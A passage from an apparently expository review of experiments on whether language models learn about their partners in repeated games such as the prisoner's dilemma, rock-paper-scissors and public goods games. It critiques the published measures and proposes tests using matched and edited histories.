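| Matched histories | Shows two histories with the same latest rounds and different earlier ones | The same chance of cooperating after both | A different chance, in the direction that suits the partner |
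| Edited histories | Deletes or changes earlier rounds and leaves the latest ones alone | No change in play | Play moves toward what the remaining evidence supports |

In all four, the evidence about the partner should lie further back than a simple fixed rule would reach.

### Regret against scripted partners

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use regret to divide "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others think or will do, into two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behavior. They measure it by the distance between the predicted and the actual moves. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to an agent by responding rationally to its behavior, and they measure it by the regret over T rounds:

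regret = Σ from t = 1 to T of (r*(t) − r(t))

Here r(t) is what the player earned in round t, and r*(t) is what the best strategy against that partner would have earned.

Their first experiment used rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Each model played 100 rounds against a partner who made the same move every time, and it also predicted the partner's moves. Llama 2 70B Chat, released in 2023, predicted 92.1% correctly. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, it would have scored 0.119 points a round below perfect play. It actually scored 0.857 below, close to the 1.0 expected from random play. A simple tabular learner, which counts past outcomes and starts without knowing the payoffs, scored 0.083 below.

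This result is now mainly of historical interest. In the same paper, a 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only 0.074 points a round against such partners. But a player can do this well without learning, because the fixed rule "play whatever beats the partner's last move" wins every round after the first against a partner that always plays the same move. Against a tit-for-tat-style partner, the same model lost 0.906 points a round, while the tabular learner lost 0.224.

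The choice of partners matters just as much in the prisoner's dilemma. The next table gives some fixed strategies' long-run regret per round, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Fixed strategy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat | Against a coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
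| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In the long run, grim trigger plays perfectly against all four partners except the unconditional cooperator, so an experimenter who left that partner out could mistake grim trigger for an excellent learner. Leaving out always defect causes a similar problem. The rule (0; 1, 1, 0, 1) opens with a defection, keeps defecting if the partner keeps cooperating, and returns to cooperation if the partner retaliates. In the long run it has no regret against always cooperate or tit-for-tat, but always defect exploits it in every round after the first.

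No memory-1 rule avoids lasting regret against all three of always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat. To exploit the unconditional cooperator, a player must keep defecting after DC, and to protect itself from the unconditional defector, it must keep defecting after DD. Once such a player defects, it never stops, which locks it into mutual defection with tit-for-tat. If it never defects, it fails to exploit the cooperator. Low regret against all three is therefore good evidence that a player uses more than the last round. The test is passable, since the small networks that Weis and colleagues trained on varied partners found the best response within a game.

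### One habit against two bots

A model can beat one partner and lose to another without learning anything about either. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared people with six models in rock-paper-scissors: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The opponents were two bots that followed their rules 80% of the time after a win or a loss and moved at random after a tie.

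The stay-upgrade bot repeats its move after a win and "upgrades" after a loss to the move that beats its last one (rock to paper, for example). The downgrade-stay bot "downgrades" after a win to the move that its last one beats (rock to scissors, for example) and repeats its move after a loss. On average, people finished 2.01 wins ahead of the stay-upgrade bot and 6.42 ahead of the downgrade-stay bot. The models finished 4.50 wins ahead of the stay-upgrade bot but 6.44 behind the downgrade-stay bot.

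Many of the models usually downgraded after a loss, and this habit alone could produce both of their results. Suppose the bot has just won with paper against rock, and the model moves to scissors. The stay-upgrade bot will probably play paper again and lose. The downgrade-stay bot will probably play rock and win again. If the model downgrades once more, it again has an 80% chance of losing, so the losing streak can last a long time.

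Zheng and colleagues also compared how players responded to each outcome, which is better evidence about learning than the number of wins. Against the downgrade-stay bot, people repeated a winning move over 20 percentage points more often. This was the right change because that bot tends to repeat a losing move. The models downgraded after a loss at nearly the same rate against each bot. Each model played each bot only three times, for 50 rounds a game, so the rankings of individual models are unreliable. The average pattern, though, is what one would expect from a fixed rule.

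Newer models have done much better against a wider range of bots. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. Each played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots, some of which tracked patterns in the model's own moves. The strongest models won more often than the 411 people who had played the same bots, and they beat more complex bots.

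No single fixed rule for replying to the last move can beat 15 bots with different patterns, so these wins are much stronger evidence of learning than beating a partner who always plays rock. Wang and colleagues also used an automated search to write short programs that predict each player's moves. The best simple program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of the opponent than the best one for people. But they acknowledge that a program can predict moves without working the way the language model does, so the win rates are the more reliable result. The human players knew that each bot's strategy was fixed, and the models' prompts followed the human instructions. A model may find it harder to learn about a partner who could change strategy at any time.

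### Partners that switch in mid-game

Tit-for-tat, a fixed rule, responds to a change in its partner's strategy faster than most learners would, so a quick response doesn't show that a model is learning. If an unconditional cooperator becomes an unconditional defector in round 26, tit-for-tat defects from round 27 onward. A learner that has seen 25 cooperative moves may reasonably wait to find out whether the first defection was a mistake.

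To tell a learner from a fixed rule, the experimenter can vary the length of the first phase. Suppose the partner cooperates for 5 rounds in some games and 40 in others, and then always defects. If the model cooperates throughout the first phase, both switches begin from the outcome CC, and a fixed memory-1 rule gives the same distribution of moves after each. A learner may respond differently after 40 rounds because it has seen more evidence that the partner cooperates. The experimenter also needs control games with no switch, to measure how play drifts as the history grows.

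*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, published in September 2025, reports that a model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover from a switch, compared with 5.4 for people. Only ten people took part, and the paper doesn't name the models. According to the abstract, the models adapted as well as people or better, but according to the list of contributions, they adapted worse.

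The measure is a bigger problem. After a partner switched from cooperation to defection, the models' cooperation fell by about 20% and then slowly rose again. The paper treats this rise as recovery, but cooperating more with an unconditional defector only loses points. Some of the payoffs are also too high. Against partners with a fixed strategy, the models cooperated in 81.4% of rounds and earned 4.25 points a round. At that rate, they could have earned at most 0.814 × 3 + 0.186 × 5, or about 3.37, even if the partner had always cooperated. If the two figures cover the same rounds, at least one must be wrong, and the comparison with people is weak evidence.

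### Histories that match in the latest rounds

An experimenter can directly test whether a model meets the definition of adaptation by writing two matched histories into otherwise identical prompts and asking for the next move. The two-round questions of Pal and colleagues were a very short version of this test.

In the example below, both partners cooperate seven times and defect three times. The last three rounds are all mutual cooperation.

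| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, in both histories | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| Partner in history A | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C | C |
| Partner in history B | C | C | C | D | D | D | C | C | C | C |

Suppose the partner either plays tit-for-tat with a 10% chance of error in each round or tosses a fair coin. In history A, all ten moves fit tit-for-tat. The likelihood ratio in its favor is

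0.9^10 / 0.5^10 ≈ 357

In history B, six moves fit tit-for-tat and four do not:

(0.9^6 × 0.1^4) / 0.5^10 ≈ 0.054

This favors the coin by about 18 to 1. A player who at first considered the two kinds of partner equally likely should now be almost certain of tit-for-tat in history A and about 95% sure of the coin in history B. The best response is to cooperate in A and, most probably, to defect in B.

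Any fixed rule that depends only on the last three rounds or fewer, or only on how many times the partner defected, gives the same chance of cooperating after both histories. If a model cooperates clearly more often after A, it must be using the order of the earlier moves, and in a way that suits the partner. The experimenter should repeat the test with many pairs of histories, because the model's response to a single pair might be due to some accidental feature of the sequence.

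The number of answers to each prompt also matters. With 50 per prompt and cooperation rates near one half, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points, so only gaps of about 20 points or more can be distinguished from sampling noise. With 200 per prompt, the standard error is 5 points.

The position of the differing rounds could also affect the result. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that the internal representation of a game's history in three open models gave extra weight to the first and most recent observations. A model might therefore miss a difference in the middle of a long history that it would notice at the start. Testing several positions would show whether a negative result comes from this bias or from a general failure to use earlier evidence.

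### Deleted and edited histories

An experimenter can also remove part of the record of a real game. If the latest rounds are kept, a memory-1 player plays as before. A learner should become less certain about the partner, and should reach a different conclusion if the edit reverses the evidence.

Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried this with GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 20 rounds against a partner that always defected. At round 14 the experimenters removed the partner's defections from the history, kept only the last three or seven rounds, or left the history unchanged as a control. Cooperation fell by 5.06 percentage points when they removed the defections and by 5.36 points in the control, so removing the defections had no visible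 effect.

Half of the runs gave the models no history, so there was nothing to edit, and these runs serve as a check on chance variation. The change in cooperation in them still ranged from −0.69 points in the control to −5.95 points in the group with "removed" defections. In the runs with a history, cooperation changed by −10.02 points in the control and −4.17 points in the group with removed defections. The difference between the edited and unedited games is therefore about as large with a history as without one, and it is probably noise.

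The lack of an effect is surprising under either explanation. The partner had defected in every round, so deleting its defections should have left a record much like that of a new game. Nearly all models that could see the history had cooperated in their first round. A memory-1 player and a learner should therefore both have gone back to cooperating, unless something else in the prompt still described the partner.

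Monoli and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to the edited history to the models' own written reflections on the game. The models wrote reflections in half of the runs, and these stayed in later prompts when the history was edited. Cooperation fell by 8.26 points in the runs with reflections and by 2.65 in the runs without them. But the gap was almost the same in the unedited control games, where cooperation fell by 7.84 points with reflections and 2.88 without, so reflection was associated with a general decline in cooperation and not specifically with resistance to the edit. Cooperation didn't recover in the runs without reflections either.

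A clearer experiment would remove the model's earlier reasoning along with the moves, and use a partner with a mixed record so that the edited history still looks natural. The experimenter could also ask the model how often its partner has defected. If the answer reflects the deleted rounds, the information is still somewhere in the prompt.

### Trust games and group coordination

Some experiments measure how players respond to each other but don't distinguish reacting to a partner from learning about it. In a trust game, a sender chooses how many points to give a receiver, the experimenter triples them, and the receiver decides how many to return. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) ran six-round trust games with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024, and compared the results with earlier data from 82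 women.

When a receiver returned a share 10 percentage points larger, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points. Without a persona, ChatGPT-4 raised its transfer by 0.3 points, while Bard lowered its by 0.5 and Claude by 2.3. The models' responses as receivers were also small, and they varied between two versions of the game. Ou and colleagues conclude that the models' responses to their partners were unstable and probably random.

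This is evidence that those early models reciprocated little, but it is weaker evidence about whether they learned about their partners. A correlation with the partner's last move measures how a player reacts to that move, and a fixed rule could produce even the strong response seen in humans. Each request also had the model play both sides of five games, so there was no independent partner for it to learn about.

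Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, looked for learning across games instead. Each player in a group of 2 to 17 submitted a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games by how much. The same group played ten games, and the models could see all earlier rounds.

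It is hard to guess how much the others will adjust. If three players see that the total is 25 too low and each adds 25, the new total is 50 too high. Ideally, the group's combined correction cancels the error exactly, so the slope of correction against error is −1. Human groups averaged a slope of −0.767, so they corrected too little and approached the target from one side. Groups made up of copies of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Llama 3.3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged −1.386, so they tended to overshoot.

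People needed 0.91 fewer rounds with each successive game when they knew only the direction of the error, and 0.57 fewer when they knew its size. Most of the models' trends were close to zero, but Gemini 2.0 Flash needed 0.89 more rounds with each game when it reasoned step by step and knew the size of the error. Some people, but no models, kept the same number for a whole game, especially in large groups, which left fewer players to coordinate.

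These groups evidently didn't learn to correct less, although they had the evidence to do so. The flat trends are less informative for models that started well, because those models had less room to improve. When they reasoned step by step and were told only the direction of the error, small groups of DeepSeek-V3 needed 6.72 rounds on average, compared with 9.29 for people. Identical copies with the same instructions and feedback also have trouble taking different roles, even if each one understands the problem.

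### Why a model may leave a cooperator alone

In the prisoner's dilemma, a model may have high regret against an unconditional cooperator for at least three reasons. It may lack evidence that the partner would tolerate defection, it may have the evidence but fail to draw that conclusion, or it may know this and still prefer to cooperate.

A model that never defects does lack the evidence. Suppose an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player both make mistakes with probability ε. As long as the model cooperates, both intend to cooperate in every round. After n cooperative moves, the likelihood ratio is

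P(n cooperations | always cooperate) / P(n cooperations | tit-for-tat) = (1 − ε)^n / (1 − ε)^n = 1

The ratio stays at 1 for any n, even if the partner occasionally makes mistakes. If the model defects once, the unconditional cooperator cooperates in the next round with probability 1 − ε, and the tit-for-tat player does so with probability ε. With ε = 0.05, one cooperative reply favors unconditional cooperation over tit-for-tat by 19 to 1.

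Getting this evidence can lower a player's score. A player that expects 30 more rounds and ignores the small chance of mistakes might test its partner by defecting once and cooperating in the next round. If the partner retaliates, the player cooperates once more to see whether the partner returns to cooperating. It then plays the best response to what it has seen. Compared with cooperating throughout, it gains 58 points against always cooperate, loses 1 against tit-for-tat and loses 58 against grim trigger. If the three partners are equally likely, the test loses a third of a point on average. A purely selfish player could reasonably keep cooperating with a cooperative partner instead of testing it, especially if it suspected that the partner might keep punishing a defection.

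Asking the model to predict its partner's moves can separate these explanations if the correct answer depends on the partner's strategy. After a long run of mutual cooperation, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger would all cooperate in the next round, so asking only about that round can't distinguish them. The experimenter can instead ask what the partner would do over the next three rounds if the model defected in the first and cooperated in the second. Always cooperate would cooperate in all three. Tit-for-tat would defect only in the second, while grim trigger would defect in both the second and the third.

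Suppose the model has defected several times without retaliation. If it predicts that the partner will keep cooperating whatever happens, but still cooperates itself, it has learned about the partner and isn't using what it learned to earn points. If it predicts retaliation despite the evidence, it has failed to learn. If its prediction is wrong but it makes the best move, it may be following a rule that happens to suit this partner.

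A model that correctly predicts its partner's move but then plays badly may be unable to work out the best reply, rather than unwilling to exploit the partner. Riemer and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3 70B Instruct the partner's actual next move. In rock-paper-scissors, it still lost 0.238 points a round. When instructed to maximize its reward, it lost 0.153, still more than the tabular learner's 0.083. Kindness is an unlikely explanation, because players gain nothing by cooperating in this game.

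In the prisoner's dilemma, the same model lost 0.767 points a round when it knew the partner's next move and was told to maximize points. The loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.25 when the prompt left out either the history or the payoff table. A stable reluctance to exploit should not depend so much on the length and content of the prompt. At least part of this model's loss seems to come from difficulty combining the information.

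It also helps to use partners against whom cooperation is the best response. A dislike of exploiting others gives a model no reason to keep defecting against tit-for-tat, where a single cooperative move can restore mutual cooperation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B predicted 88.9% of the moves of a tit-for-tat-style partner in the prisoner's dilemma. It still lost 4.789 points a round on the payoff scale of Riemer and colleagues, compared with 0.248 for the tabular learner, and generosity does not easily explain that loss.

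### How far to trust a stated prediction

A model's measured accuracy at predicting its partner's moves depends on how the experimenter asks for the prediction. In rock-paper-scissors against a partner who never changed its move, Mixtral 8x7B predicted 96.7% of moves correctly when Riemer and colleagues took its most probable next word as the prediction. Its accuracy fell to 59.6% when they asked it a question, and to 33.5%, about chance, when they asked it to reason first. Since the model predicted this partner almost perfectly under one method, its low accuracy under another may reflect how it was asked rather than a failure to learn about the partner.

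DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B showed the opposite gap from Llama 2. It correctly predicted only 63.7% of the constant partner's moves but played almost perfectly against that partner. An experimenter who relied on its predictions would have underestimated how well it could play.

The prediction and the move should also come from prompts that describe the partner in the same way. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) measures whether models make the best response to their own stated beliefs in card and board games such as Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card poker. Agreement was only 5% to 24% of the way from chance to full consistency. But the belief question described an opponent who couldn't be exploited, while the action question didn't describe the opponent at all, and the paper lists this difference as the main alternative explanation for the low agreement. It also compares agreement with each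 game's chance level, which ranges from 12% to 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, a random move is the best response half of the time, so 50% agreement there is no better than chance.

### Reading beliefs from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for its beliefs without relying on what it writes. Sobotka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with two moves and random payoffs. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to estimate from each model's activations how often its partner chose each move. The probes' estimates were more accurate than the ones the models stated. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that, across their experiments, acting optimally on the beliefs the probes decoded would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games.

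A probe can find information that the model never uses, or do some of the inference itself. Sobotka and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of probe directly on the information in the prompt. This probe identified the partner's strategy almost as well as the probe of the model's internal state, because the strategy is little more than the frequency of past moves. The probes therefore show that the partner's record was available when the model chose its move, but they are weaker evidence that the model had drawn a conclusion from it.

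Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked a model's beliefs about its partner alongside its decisions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, played 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted partners. It had access to the ten most recent rounds. The experimenters interrupted its reasoning after every sentence and asked multiple-choice questions about which of the five types the partner was and whether to cooperate or defect. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output.

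| Partner | Correct type, before reasoning | Correct type, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The best evidence of learning comes from games against the unconditional cooperator. The average probability the model assigned to the correct type rose from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 1.0 in the last ten. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.60 to 0.98, so it evidently had no firm disposition against exploiting a partner. Against the random partner, the model usually made the best move without identifying the type, because the best move was to defect, which it also tended to do when uncertain.

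Beliefs tended to settle before decisions. The belief about an unconditional cooperator typically settled 40% of the way through the reasoning, and the belief about tit-for-tat after 88%, while the decision settled at about 98% against every partner. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the decision better than changes in the decision predicted later changes in belief. This pattern would be expected if the model based its move on its belief. It could also be partly due to the format, since the prompt asked the model to think about the opponent and to put its final action last. The belief question listed the five types, so it may have suggested ideas that the model would not otherwise have considered.

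The model often settled on a wrong belief and kept it. As games went on, it expressed less confusion, whether or not its belief was correct. Against tit-for-tat, the average probability it assigned to the correct partner type fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, and its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with a wrong identification, the model had identified the partner correctly earlier in its reasoning but then changed its answer.

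Tirapongprasert and colleagues point out that not all of these mistakes are errors of inference, because different partners can produce the same ten visible rounds. If all ten show mutual defection, they fit always defect, tit-for-tat and an already provoked grim trigger equally well. The mistake is then failing to look for evidence. One cooperative move would distinguish tit-for-tat from the other two, because only tit-for-tat would return it.

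The moves alone are also consistent with a fixed rule. In one game against the unconditional cooperator, the model cooperated for seven rounds and defected for the remaining 23. A rule that usually cooperates after CC, but never cooperates again once it has defected, would often produce this pattern. It would also end up in permanent mutual defection with tit-for-tat. The case for learning therefore depends on the belief readings and on the finding that the model cooperated more with tit-for-tat in rounds where it had identified that strategy. Matched histories would test for learning without relying on the readings, and they would be easy to write for a model that sees only ten rounds.

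## Changing the partner, its label or the game's known end

An experimenter can change whether the partner stays the same or is new in each round, how the prompt describes the partner, and whether the players know which round is the last, all without changing the payoffs of any round. The table shows how three kinds of player respond to each change. One of them, the planner, cares only about its own points and works out the consequences of its moves.

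| Change | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new partner in every round | Keeps cooperating | Always cooperates, or copies the previous partner's move | Defects, unless later partners will see its record |
| A different label for the partner | Keeps cooperating | Follows the same rule | Changes its play if the label changes its forecast of the partner's moves |
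| A known last round | Cooperates in it | Copies the partner's move from the round before | Defects in it, whatever the partner has done |

Tit-for-tat can respond to new partners in two ways because its definition assumes a single partner. If each new partner starts a new game, tit-for-tat cooperates every time and looks like an unconditional cooperator. If it copies the last move it saw, even if a previous partner made it, one partner's defection makes it defect against the next.

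### Partners and strangers

In experiments with people, economists call it partner matching when the same players stay together for the whole game, and stranger matching when the experimenter redraws the pairs after every round. A stranger can't return a favor or punish a defection later, so the difference in cooperation between the two conditions measures how much people cooperate for the sake of future rounds with the same person. Strangers in a small group may meet again by chance, so some experimenters make sure that no two people meet twice.

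People usually cooperate less with strangers. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, cite a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time with changing partners. Gao and Raffo ran a similar comparison with five small open models. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma 7B cooperated 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing partners, while Phi Mini MoE's cooperation rate rose from 28% to 50%.

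The experiment can't establish that Qwen is an unconditional cooperator, though it looks like one. Cooperation was always option B, for blue, and B always came first in the prompt, so a model that preferred that letter or position would have produced the same record. Qwen also scored exactly 300 points in each condition, or 3 points in each of 100 rounds, which was possible only if its partner cooperated every time too. Qwen therefore never faced a defection, and tit-for-tat or grim trigger would have made the same moves.

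The comparison between conditions is also hard to interpret because three things changed at once. In the changing-partner condition, Gao and Raffo told the model that its opponent would vary, left out the opponent's record, and paired the model with an agent that had no memory. The memoryless agent is a reasonable substitute for a new player in every round, but it can't retaliate. In the fixed condition both players had a memory, so one defection could start a long exchange of defections. Phi's higher cooperation with "changing" partners might come from the absence of such exchanges rather than from how it treats strangers.

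Gao and Raffo also appear to have run each model only once per condition. A hundred rounds of one game are much weaker evidence than a hundred separate games, because an early defection can affect every later round. A better test would use scripted partners, randomize the letters, and repeat each game many times. Its two prompts would list the same earlier moves and differ only in whether one player or several made them.

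### Constant and changing partners in CoopEval

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compared one-shot games, constant partners and changing partners in a much larger experiment. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts included an instruction to maximize total points and used neutral names for the moves, such as A0 and A1. Each model stated a probability for each move, and the program used those probabilities to draw one at random. This avoids the difficulty that language models have in randomizing their own choices.

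The models played four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs were 2 for CC, 0 for CD, 3 for DC and 1 for DD.
- **Public goods game:** three players each decided whether to contribute to a common pool, which grew by half and was then shared equally.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differed, both received the lower one, plus 2 points for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other.
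- **Trust game:** one player decided whether to invest, while the other decided whether to share the returns.

In the repeated conditions, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round after each one and listed the outcomes of the last three rounds. With changing partners, Tewolde and colleagues drew new partners at random each round and showed each model its partner's recent record. A second version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners. The table scales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

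| Game | One-shot | Constant partner | Changing partners, own records | Changing partners, longer records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.072 | 0.587 | 0.321 | 0.227 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the number on this scale equals the share of cooperative moves. In the trust game, it measures only how often the first player invests, because the two players together get 20 points after an investment and 8 without one, whatever the second player does. A second player who kept everything would not lower the 0.89 directly, though doing so might discourage later investments.

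The newer models nearly always defected in the one-shot games, so they don't cooperate unconditionally, at least when told to maximize points. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half of the time, and even it contributed in only about a fifth of public goods games. The newer models weren't simply playing tit-for-tat either, since tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round even when there is only one. They evidently changed their rule when the prompt described a repeated game. A model that plans ahead would do this, but so would one that had learned from its training text that people defect in one-shot dilemmas and cooperate in repeated ones.

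The instruction to maximize points doesn't have the same effect in every prompt. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their questions about a repeated game, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to almost always defecting. In CoopEval, GPT-4o had the same goal but still took part in mostly cooperative games with constant partners. CoopEval also asked it to reason step by step and stated the chance of another round, and either difference might matter.

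### Why cooperation fell when the partners changed

Average welfare fell from 0.587 with a constant partner to 0.321 with changing ones, but the drop doesn't isolate the effect of facing a stranger. The models with changing partners also saw records, which were long and nested in the second version. They met a mixed population, whereas in the constant condition Tewolde and colleagues kept each combination of models together for a whole game, so two cooperative models could cooperate however the others played. No condition had new partners without records, so the results don't show how much cooperation the records supported.

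The drop also doesn't show that the models saw less reason to cooperate. In theory, records can make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player, because defecting now loses it the cooperation of later partners. A simple fixed rule also predicts a drop. Suppose one player in six always defects. The other five cooperate in round one, then copy their current partner's move from its previous round. With the same partner throughout, this rule is tit-for-tat.

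With changing partners, defections spread. A player who defects against the unconditional defector now has a defection on its own record, so its next partner defects against it as well. In a large population, cooperative moves make up a share of (5/6)^t of all moves in round t. With a probability δ of another round, the weighted average is

(1 − δ) · Σ from t = 1 of δ^(t − 1) · (5/6)^t = (1 − δ)(5/6) / (1 − 5δ/6)

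At δ = 0.8 this comes to 0.50. When the same players stay in constant pairs, the average over all pairings, including self-play, is 0.72. Cooperation is almost a third lower in the first condition, even though the players follow the same rule in both and make no plans.

The same calculation may explain a result that Tewolde and colleagues call counterintuitive. With changing partners, the models appeared to cooperate more when another round was less likely, although a player that plans ahead then has less reason to cooperate. Every game ran for a fixed number of rounds, and the averages gave later rounds less weight when δ was lower. If cooperation declines during a game, a lower δ therefore raises the average even if no player changes its behavior. The next table compares the simple rule with the observed cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, for partners with short records.

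| Chance of another round | Rule, changing partners | Observed, changing partners | Rule, constant partner | Observed, constant partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The rule produces the steady fall with changing partners and the lack of a clear trend with a constant one, but it is only a sketch. With the longer records, the observed values did not fall steadily (0.47, 0.36 and 0.41). The models also cooperated more when the records covered two rounds instead of three, which a rule based only on the last round can't explain. A model that defected whenever the record contained a defection might behave this way, since a longer record is more likely to contain one. Unweighted cooperation rates for each round would show whether the models responded to δ.

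The first round gives a fairer comparison between constant and changing partners, because no player has a record yet. With changing partners, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in at least half of its first moves in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. However, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of these games even with a constant partner, so part of their low cooperation comes from how they approach the game itself.

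### Telling a model that it is playing itself

A label changes what a model knows about its partner before either player has moved. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested one such label in a 20-round public goods game. In each round, both players received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. A player who contributed C points when the two contributions totaled T earned

10 − C + 1.6T/2

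Each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to that player, so a planner who takes the partner's contribution as given contributes nothing in a single round. If the partner is a copy that will contribute the same amount, C, each player earns 10 + 0.6C points, so contributing everything is best. The label "yourself" could therefore lead two careful planners to opposite choices, depending on whether they treat a copy's choice as tied to their own.

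In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B. Half of the prompts described the partner as "another AI agent", and the other half falsely gave it the model's own name. Each model was also instructed to favor collective welfare or its own payoff, or given no such instruction, and each combination ran for 100 games. The table shows how much the own-name label changed the average contribution, in points per round, for four of the nine combinations of instructions to GPT-4o and Claude.

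| Instructions to GPT-4o and Claude | GPT-4o, first study | GPT-4o, second study | Claude, first study | Claude, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective and collective | −2.25 | −0.47 | −0.44 | −0.26 |
| None and none | +0.51 | +0.30 | +0.47 | +0.18 |
| Collective and selfish | −2.04 | −0.99 | +3.85 | −0.32 |
| Selfish and selfish | +2.98 | +0.15 | +3.25 | +0.53 |

In the first study, the label made GPT-4o less generous when its instructions were collective and more generous when they were selfish. One passage of the paper states that contributions fell when both models were selfish, but the paper's figures and later summary show that they rose. For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the partner's name in every round, and no longer asked for reasons before a move. Most of the large effects shrank, and Claude's increase of 3.85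 points became a small decrease. Because they made all three changes at once, the results don't show which of them mattered.

Claude sometimes remarked on the repeated reminders in its reasoning, once noting that it had reached the seventh, and sometimes took them as a hint to reconsider its strategy. Such remarks were rare, but they occurred only with the own-name label. In those games, the repetition itself may have affected Claude's play.

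The experiment also lacked a condition in which the prompt named some other model. It compared a specific name with no name, so the effect might come from naming any capable model. A follow-up could tell GPT-4o that its partner is Claude Sonnet 4, which was true in these games. If its contributions changed by the same amount, the effect would have nothing to do with playing itself. The prompt also works as intended only if a model recognizes its own name. In one game, Claude took "Claude Sonnet 4" to mean that it faced another AI rather than a human, which is not the same as recognizing a copy of itself.

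In a third study the label was true, and four copies of the same model played together for 50 games under each instruction. With collective instructions, the own-name label raised Claude's contributions by up to about 2.5 points and Llama's by up to 1.5. With selfish instructions, it lowered Llama's contributions, raised Qwen's and had no significant effect on Claude's. It had no significant effect on GPT-4o's contributions under any instruction. The effect on Claude under collective instructions was the opposite of that in the first two studies, but the group size and the number of labeled players had also changed.

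These results are good evidence that a label can change contributions, since most models' contributions in the first study already differed by 2 to 3 points between labels in round one. However, they provide little evidence of a stable attitude toward copies. Later rounds are also hard to interpret, because a higher opening contribution can lead the partner to contribute more, which then affects what the first player contributes.

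An experimenter could test for learning by having a scripted partner play the same moves under every label. A model that learns should rely on the label at first and then increasingly on the partner's moves, so the difference in its play between labels should shrink over the game. If the difference is the same after 50 rounds, the model isn't using the partner's behavior to correct what the prompt led it to expect.

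### Cooperation in a known last round

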